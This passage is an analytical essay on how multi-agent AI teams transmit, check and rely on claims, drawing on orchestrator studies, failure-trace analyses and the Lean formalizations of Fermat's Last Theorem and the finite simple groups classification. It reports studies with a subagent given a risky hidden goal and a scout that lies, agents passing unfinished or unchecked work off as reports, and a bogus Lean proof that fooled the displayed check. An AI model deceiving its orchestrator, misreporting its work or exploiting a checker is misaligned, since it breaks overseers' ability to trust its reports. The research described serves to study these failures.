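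A poor indicator of a subagent's reliability can be worse than no indicator. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how orchestrators respond to a subagent's displayed identity, such as its model name or model family. They tested eight orchestrating models, including the frontier models GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, in 16 combinations of model and agent software. In every task, one of four subagents had a goal that made its advice risky, while the other three worked in the user's interest. The researchers could change a subagent's label without changing the underlying model.

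The orchestrators obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were accurate and in 74.6% when they were reversed. The labels thus influenced which evidence the orchestrators collected, before there was any report to assess. Mao and colleagues tried three countermeasures with one orchestrator, and hiding the labels helped most consistently. Certifying the labels as genuine, which does not show that the advice is good, left more harm at the end of tasks in all three kinds of software.

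Even when another subagent contradicted the risky advice, the orchestrators still acted on it in an average of 72.0% of cases. The figure was 48.6% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 92.0% for Kimi-K3 in the same software. When the orchestrators had to consult all four subagents and one recommended a dangerous action, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%, so the orchestrators often had a defeater in their context and did not act on it.

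The 72.0% applies only to runs in which a contradiction arrived, and no contradiction arrived in about half of the tasks with all four subagents. A language model scored the runs, and its scores agreed well but not perfectly with those of human experts. The tasks were about taking safe actions rather than reporting facts, and an orchestrator might be more careful with two conflicting load limits than with two conflicting recommendations.

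When the orchestrators did change course, the risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks if the correction came before the first action, and in 56.5% if it came later. Unlike in the financial pipeline comparison, the orchestrators in both groups could act on the correction, although the tasks in the two groups may have differed in other ways.

It is unclear whether stronger models are better at resisting bad reports. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that they are not, describing large models as reaching near-total consensus with hardly any correction while small models stay more independent. But Mao and colleagues found that the frontier model revised its decisions after new evidence more readily than the cheaper model in all four model families they tested. Both findings may be right, since persuading equals and overruling a subagent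 are different tasks.

### How the structure of a team affects errors

Whether a single mistake spreads also depends on who reads whose messages. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one false claim at a time in teams built with six common software frameworks. They counted an agent as having adopted the claim if its output stated it or depended on it. For example, a route plan that sends a 20-tonne lorry over the bridge depends on a false load limit even if it never mentions the limit, so a search for the wrong number would miss it.

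Xie and colleagues model the spread like an infection. Let β be the probability that an agent adopts the claim from a message that contains it, and δ the probability that an agent drops the claim again in the next round. Let ρ be a number that measures how densely messages circulate in the team, known in mathematics as the spectral radius of the network. While few agents hold the claim, it tends to spread if

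βρ > δ

For an orchestrator that repeatedly exchanges messages with *k* subagents that do not talk to one another, ρ is the square root of *k*. If β is 0.1 and δ is 0.2, then with three subagents βρ is about 0.17, which is below δ, and the false claim tends to die out. With nine, βρ is 0.3, which is above δ, and the claim tends to spread. If each subagent reports only once and never hears back, messages do not circulate and ρ is 0. The claim then cannot keep spreading, but a low ρ does not make the answer safe, because the claim can still reach it in one step.

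To stop such errors, Xie and colleagues added software that traces where each claim came from and intervenes when a false one starts to spread. With it, the team resisted the error in over 89% of cases, up from 32%. The software both kept a record and acted on it, so this does not show that a record alone would protect a team. The result complements the test with FEVER claims, in which agents had a record but nothing stopped them from passing on an unsupported claim.

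Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams with and without a central orchestrator across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, while central coordination held this to 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced as they worked, and not how many more wrong answers the teams gave. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

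In the independent teams, a program joined the agents' outputs without comparing them. A central orchestrator could compare reports and ask for more work, and Kim and colleagues attribute the lower figure to this. They gave teams and single agents the same total budget of steps, so the orchestrator's advantage did not come from extra computing. But the two kinds of team also divided the work differently, so checking may not explain all of the difference.

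The benefit of an orchestrator depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, centrally coordinated teams failed 36.9% of the time, compared with 65.1% for single agents. In a planning task in the game Minecraft, they failed 71.8% of the time, compared with 43.2% for single agents. Subagents could search different sources in parallel in the financial task. Each step of the planning task depended on the one before, and dividing it created needless work.

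The financial result is the clearest case here of a team finding correct answers that a single agent missed. If the orchestrator knew those answers, it may have been the first in the chain to know them. But it could have inferred them by combining different findings, as in the class 3 bridge example. The experiment also did not test whether any subagent reported an answer without knowing it.

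## Records of agent teams at work

In experiments with planted errors, researchers choose the false claim and the point where it enters the team. They can use logs of ordinary runs to see what agents check when nobody has planted an error. Most teams write prose or code that no program can certify as correct, but a few have worked on formal mathematics, where a program checks every step of each proof.

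### Checks that nobody made

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) classified failures by reading traces, the step-by-step logs of what each agent wrote and did. Expert annotators studied 150 traces closely and agreed well on the labels (kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). The full dataset has more than 1,600 traces from seven software frameworks. The taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and problems with verification.

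Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, lists the share of failures in each failure mode. Missing or incomplete verification accounts for 8.2% and incorrect verification for 9.1%, together roughly one failure in six. Withheld information accounts for only 0.85%. These shares are approximate, and *Maat* (2026) leaves them out because they differ between revisions of the taxonomy.

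Newer data also suggest that withholding is a rare cause of failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analyses 3,211 failed runs, and poor information sharing was among the rarest of its 26 labels. But a list of failures leaves out every unchecked claim that turned out to be true. If subagent B copies the bridge's load limit from an unknown web page and the number is right, no failure is recorded, yet on most theories the orchestrator has not learned the limit. The failure shares therefore don't show how often agents rely on claims that nobody checked. Cemri and colleagues also state that the 2025 traces came from models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. These models are now several generations old.

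Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, looked more directly at whether agents check each other's claims. They recorded more than 2,500 runs with recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. Each agent worked for a different person or organisation and had its own private documents and tools. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but no agent in any trace reopened a source to test another agent's factual claim. One lead agent accepted website text that another agent had quoted, and reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without fetching any pages itself.

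This is the clearest record of agents relaying claims, but the design of the tasks explains part of the relaying. In one family of tasks, only one agent could browse the web, so the others could not open the page. The tagging was also automated and may have missed some checks. Finally, the agents had separate employers, unlike subagents that share an orchestrator, though the legal tasks come close to that arrangement because a lead agent gathers material from specialists.

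The reliability of a team's conclusion depends on which reports it relies on. A conclusion that needs every report to be right is less reliable than the weakest of them, because independent risks of error add up. Errors in the weakest agent's report do no harm if the conclusion doesn't rely on it. Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore oversimplify when they conclude that a team without built-in checks is only as reliable as its least reliable member.

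A weak report can also come to seem more certain as agents pass it along. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline in which the later agents committed to a confident probability without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance. A reader who saw only the final probability could not have told how little evidence supported it.

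### Facts that stay with one agent

Agents withhold information much more often in tasks that depend on sharing it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which groups of four agents chose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts known to all four agents favoured the worse option. The decisive facts, which favoured the better option, were divided among the agents so that each knew something the others didn't.

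A single agent with all the facts chose the better option nearly every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 voted for it in about 85% of 400 runs, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on the other models. As in studies of people, discussion tended to settle on what everyone already knew.

These groups satisfied the distributed-support principle, since each had all the information needed to know which option was better. The result doesn't count against the principle, which states only a minimum requirement, but it shows that a team can meet that requirement and still miss the answer.

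The test results are consistent with the low share of withholding in failed runs. An annotator can label a fact as withheld only after noticing that some agent had it and that it would have mattered, which is harder in an ordinary trace than in a test designed around the fact. Many ordinary tasks may also give every agent the information it needs.

A fact can be missing from the final answer even when no agent withholds it. In the runs Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, lead agents sometimes stated that a document was "not provided" when another agent had it and none had requested it. In Silo-Bench, a set of 1,620 experiments that Meiklejohn summarises, agents exchanged the right information but failed to combine it into a correct answer. Even with complete reports, an orchestrator may not draw the conclusion they support.

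Anthropic also tested whether an agent notices that a source is lying. The agent made a series of decisions, such as choosing a route, using reports from four scouts whose observations partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. The agent could detect the lies because the overlap meant that a false report would eventually contradict an honest one. An orchestrator that gives each subagent a separate part of the task saves effort, but it has no overlapping reports to compare.

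Agents that review one another's work can produce results that nobody had before. Anthropic asked 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects and review one another's findings, while a separate agent decided which flaws were valid and new. The team running on Mythos Preview found 266. If the deciding agent judged correctly, these were new facts about the software that did not come from a person. However, the count would include any false findings it accepted. Copies of one model may also agree for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their code exactly the same name.

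*Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's advice to developers, describes other ways a report can mislead. The model may start more subagents than a task needs. It also sometimes stops before the work is done, ending with a list of what remains or giving up at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. This happens more often at low and medium effort, and Anthropic recommends low effort for large numbers of fast subagents. The orchestrator may then receive unfinished work as a report. A list of what remains is useful because it gives the orchestrator a reason not to accept any conclusion that depends on the missing steps. Surplus subagents may return agreeing reports that add little evidence.

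The guide also covers how to make final reports easier to follow after long tasks. This helps readers understand a report's claims, but a clearly written claim can still be poorly supported.

### How a claim travelled in the Fermat proof

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* records that in August 2026 a team of Claude agents wrote a version that a computer can check. The work took about eleven days and produced 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code.

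The agents wrote in Lean, a proof assistant and programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. Its core, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. The only mathematics people wrote for the run was the one-line statement of the goal, but they also commented on priorities. Anthropic quotes one request to have Mazur's theorem done soon. The agents also built on a great deal of earlier human work. They followed a published account of Wiles's argument, used Lean's main mathematical library (Mathlib), and adapted 106 files from two human projects.

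Their first attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared map of which statements depend on which. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove2Me* that the platform stores each statement separately from its proof. An agent posts a statement with a placeholder for the proof. If the statement is too hard to prove directly, an agent can split it into smaller ones and show that they imply it. Other agents can then work on the smaller ones.

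Before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written. On the second day, an agent reviewing part of the argument for Mazur's theorem worked through the algebra by hand and confirmed that the statement held. On the ninth day, the agents found that a statement was false as written and corrected it. Less than three hours later, they had proved the whole branch that depended on it.

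These reviews were useful but fallible. On the last morning, an agent reported that it had approved a lemma that turned out to be false. Another agent had found the counterexample by calculating a case that the reviewer had only argued about. That evening, after another agent objected, a reviewer found a mistake in its approval of a different lemma. It had inferred that two maps were equal because multiplying them by some number gave the same result. This doesn't follow. On a clock, for example, doubling either two or eight gives four.

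In one excerpt, an agent that needed a certain class number misremembered it, got confused by its own calculation and decided to "just trust" another agent's answer of 2. It then worked the number out another way and also got 2. The second calculation gave the agent its own grounds for a claim it would otherwise have relayed entirely on the other agent's word.

An agent completed a statement by submitting a proof. The platform accepted the proof only if it matched the statement exactly and contained no placeholder or extra assumption, apart from the smaller statements it openly depended on. Once the smaller statements had proofs too, the platform marked the larger one "proved", and agents could use it without reading the proof.

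The agents built on one another's main results but often proved the small supporting facts again. According to Anthropic's record, about 40% of the theorems stated in the proof files are exact copies of theorems in other files, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.

### Reading a mark and trusting an estimate

On the fifth evening, the platform marked a theorem of Barry Mazur's as proved. Three agents recorded this between 9:43:05 and 9:43:30 pm. All three had read the same mark, so the second and third notes added almost no evidence that the theorem had a proof.

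The agents had good reason to rely on the mark, because it depended on whether Lean had accepted the proofs and an agent's confidence could not affect it.

When the platform marked the final theorem closed at 10:00 pm on the eleventh day, several agents queried it themselves before announcing the result. One of them still had an older reading that listed the theorem as open. Another called the mark a "momentous claim" and decided to check again before reporting it. These checks show that current models can return to a source in at least some settings, although Shekkizhar and colleagues saw no agent do so in their runs. The excerpts can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because Claude chose most of them. The new queries went to the same platform, so they could correct an outdated or misread status but not an error in the platform itself.

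Soon afterwards, a person on the team asked whether the whole theorem was now formalised. An agent replied that the accurate description for now was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". An orchestrator would need this kind of report from a subagent, one that gives the source of the claim and the check still missing. A flat "yes" would have turned out to be true, but it would have hidden that the platform had checked each proof only against the statements it used.

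The agents also exchanged estimates of how long work would take, which Lean could not check. On the fourth day, an agent noticed that the proof of a lemma, which another agent had labelled as a few days' work, relied on Ribet's level lowering. This was one of the deepest parts of the argument, and the project estimated it would take months. Anyone planning from the label would have missed this dependency.

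The agent was right about the dependency, but the estimate of "months" was wrong too, as the team finished level lowering a week later. Other estimates were also too long. One step that an agent had passed on as "weeks" of work took two hours and sixteen minutes. On the morning of the fifth day, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, but the agents finished it that evening.

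An orchestrator would need such estimates to divide up the work, so these errors could have wasted a lot of time, but they could not have made Lean accept a false theorem. The same agents' claims therefore varied widely in quality, depending on whether anything outside the agents tested them.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how 1,000 agents repeated the proof in 28.7 hours. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, which is closer to an orchestrator with subagents than the first run was. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes in a database instead of using Prove2Me. They submitted proofs to a shared code repository, where a grader checked them. The new proof was one-seventh as long as the first.

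The repeat relied on the first run, so it was not an independent rediscovery. The agents received 60 statements to prove, the definitions those statements used, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 lemmas already proved in the first run. This gave the later team both finished results and information about which steps to aim for. The team still had to prove each of the 60 statements, so it did not have to take them on trust. A false note in the database could have misled a helper, but the finished proof still had to pass the grader.

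### What the checker guarantees

The mark on the platform did not rule out circular reasoning. Suppose one agent proves statement A by assuming B, and another proves B by assuming A. Each proof is valid and could pass a check limited to the statements it uses, but together they establish neither A nor B. Research reports can contain a similar circle if two pages cite each other and neither has another source.

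The team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform on the morning after the final theorem was proved, and built them as a single project the next day. The build would have failed if any placeholder had remained or if the final theorem had depended on any axiom other than Lean's three standard ones, which Mathlib also uses.

Two external tools then checked the released files. One, comparator, confirmed that the agents had proved exactly the statement in a separate reference file, and replayed the whole proof through Lean's kernel. The other, nanoda, is an independent version of the kernel written in a different programming language, and it accepted every declaration. A bug in Lean's kernel could have let a false proof through only if nanoda had a matching fault, so these checks are much better evidence than three agents reading the same mark.

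*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows why the list of axioms matters. It presents a bogus proof, a few lines long, that Lean displayed as correct. The proof exploited a mismatch between the logical definition of a text-handling function and the compiled program that runs it. The kernel was not at fault. The bogus proof required trusting the compiler too, and this appeared as an extra axiom when the company printed the list. The final check of the Fermat proof allowed only the three standard axioms, so it would have rejected a proof of this kind.

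Lean guarantees that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement means what its label suggests. For example, a formal statement that every bridge on the moon can carry 18 tonnes is easy to prove because the moon has no bridges. The label "moon bridges are strong" would mislead anyone who read only the label and that it was proved. A formal statement can also omit a condition or use a definition that differs slightly from the usual one. Chen and colleagues cite an automated audit in which only about 43% of proved statements matched their intended meaning.

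To reduce this risk, Prove2Me can give the formal statement to a separate agent that has not seen the original source and so cannot fill in the intended meaning from memory. The agent translates the statement back into ordinary mathematics, and a person compares the translation with the source. But the translation is itself an unchecked report, and a person who cannot read Lean has to rely on it.

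Labels were a problem in the Fermat proof. In an assessment of the result published by Anthropic, Claude wrote that the theorems the agents called "Mazur", "Ribet" and "Wiles" are restricted versions that cover only the cases the argument needed. An agent that read "Mazur proved" and assumed the general theorem would have believed something the proof did not support. Lean would have rejected the step if the agent had then tried to use the general theorem in another proof, but a person who repeated the claim in an article would have had no such warning.

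The final theorem is much safer because it involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a reader who knows these can compare the formal statement with the familiar one. The build also derives Mathlib's own version of Fermat's Last Theorem from the agents' version, so an odd definition within the proof could not have weakened the result.

### Errors in published proofs

Mathematicians also rely on claims they have not checked. In June 1993, Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a series of lectures. Two months into the review, a reviewer asked a question that exposed a serious gap. Wiles took about a year to repair it, with help from Richard Taylor. People who accepted the theorem on Wiles's word that summer believed something true, but on most accounts of knowledge they did not yet know it, because the argument behind their belief did not work.

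The classification of finite simple groups is a much larger example. Finite groups describe symmetry mathematically, and the classification lists all the simple ones, from which every other finite group is built. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Each mathematician had to take other people's results on trust.

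In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a complete version in Lean. Its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the result has about 43.1 million lines. Translating the published arguments exposed many problems. Most were minor, such as typos, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but Axiom singled out 34 departures from the published record as important.

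The most serious flaw was in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which is part of the classification. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report the flaw in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, and they avoided it by taking another route. *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, identifies the argument as one Walter published in 1986. One of the argument's key claims fails for the group PSL₂(49).

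This theorem is true despite the counterexample to a step in its 1986 proof. But for nearly 40 years, any mathematician who had no good grounds for believing it beyond that proof had a belief that was true and reasonable but was not knowledge, because the step fails. People who learned the theorem from that mathematician were in no better position. The claim spread accurately through journals and reputation, but that didn't repair the step. A mathematician with a sound alternative argument could have known the theorem all along.

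The new proof has a problem with labels that the Fermat proof mostly avoids. Stating the classification requires definitions of 16 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones, including the Monster, which has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. To be sure that Axiom has proved the classification, a reader must know that the Lean definitions describe the groups mathematicians mean. Lean cannot confirm this, so the reader must have the expertise to check the definitions or trust someone who does.

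### What was newly known, and by whom

Anyone who learned from the agents that Fermat's Last Theorem is true could have learned it from Wiles instead. Carter and Nickel considered this overdetermination objection. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a grant to formalise the theorem, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the agents' result but a great deal about formalisation, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

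The new facts are about the proof. One is that Fermat's Last Theorem has a complete Lean proof that depends only on the three standard axioms. Each agent wrote a small part of the proof, so none could have established this alone. They learned this from the platform's mark, and the team confirmed it with the later checks.

It is debatable whether the agents already knew this at 10:01 pm. Later checks found no bad proof, which suggests that the mark could not easily have been false. If so, a safety account of knowledge supports the claim that they knew. But at least one agent understood that the platform checked proofs separately, which gave it a reason to wait for the full check. The team removed that reason for doubt within a day or two.

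Here a group of agents made something knowable that no member had known before. This does not refute the speaker-knowledge requirement. If agents can know things, each one could know that its own statement followed from others. The platform then combined these results, much as an orchestrator could combine two reports about a class 3 bridge. No agent had to tell another that the whole proof was complete without knowing that it was. Burge's idea of collective knowledge also fits. If models have no beliefs, the people who read the results of the checks were the first to know, and they learned from an instrument.

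The intermediate statements come closest to ordinary transmission. Many are technical or restricted versions of known results, and probably nobody had written them down in that form. An agent that proved one was then the first to know it, and others could learn it from the platform. But an agent could also have got a proof accepted by trial and error, without understanding why it worked. In that case it learned from Lean that the statement was true, as the other agents did.

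The errors that Axiom's team found are new knowledge that people can confirm more easily. A group theorist can check that the 1986 argument fails by examining only the faulty step and the counterexample, ignoring the other 43 million lines, and then no longer has to trust an agent to know it.

The project also led to a new theorem. 虎嗅网 reports that it fills the gap in the 1986 argument and builds on a theory that the group theorist Ronald Solomon developed in 1976, and that Solomon and Richard Lyons worked on the repair. 虎嗅网 credits the AI system with discovering and proving the theorem, while 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026) describes the agents as taking part in constructing it. If an agent found the theorem first, the people who learned it had little reason to rely on the agent's report, because they could check the proof in Lean.

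### A research report without a checker

A prose report gives the orchestrator much less to rely on than a Lean proof does. A Lean proof has to fit a fixed statement, but the claim in a research report can change as each agent rewrites it, and no program stops the work when "the inspection report gives 18 tonnes" becomes "the limit is 18 tonnes". A Lean proof also makes all its assumptions explicit, while a report may cite a page that doesn't support the sentence or that the subagent never opened.

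The false lemma from the last morning of the Fermat run had passed a review before a second agent happened to catch it. If that agent had missed it, someone would have tried to prove the lemma and failed, because a consistent system has no valid proof of a false statement. In a research team, a false claim that has passed review can go straight into the final answer, because no later step has to fail when the claim is false.

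Developers can imitate parts of the Fermat arrangement. They can require agents to cite a source for every claim, and use software to check that quotations and numbers match the source. They can ask a separate agent that hasn't seen the claim to state what the source supports, then compare its statement with the claim. They can also look for sources that depend only on one another. The software check can be nearly as strict as Lean's, because it compares text with text. The other checks need an agent's or a person's judgment, as did the reviews that let false lemmas through.

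Even a perfect check of the reasoning would not show whether the starting points are true. The Fermat proof starts from three axioms that mathematicians have long used and examined, while a report about a bridge starts from web pages, databases and inspection records, any of which may be wrong or out of date. Subagent D could write its calculation in Lean and prove that a limit of 18 tonnes follows from its tables and formula. Lean would catch arithmetic errors, even two that cancelled out, but it would accept the same proof if the tables described a different bridge or the formula were meant for another type of bridge. To rule that out, an engineer or an agent has to compare the tables and formula with the bridge itself, or with records that someone made by examining it.
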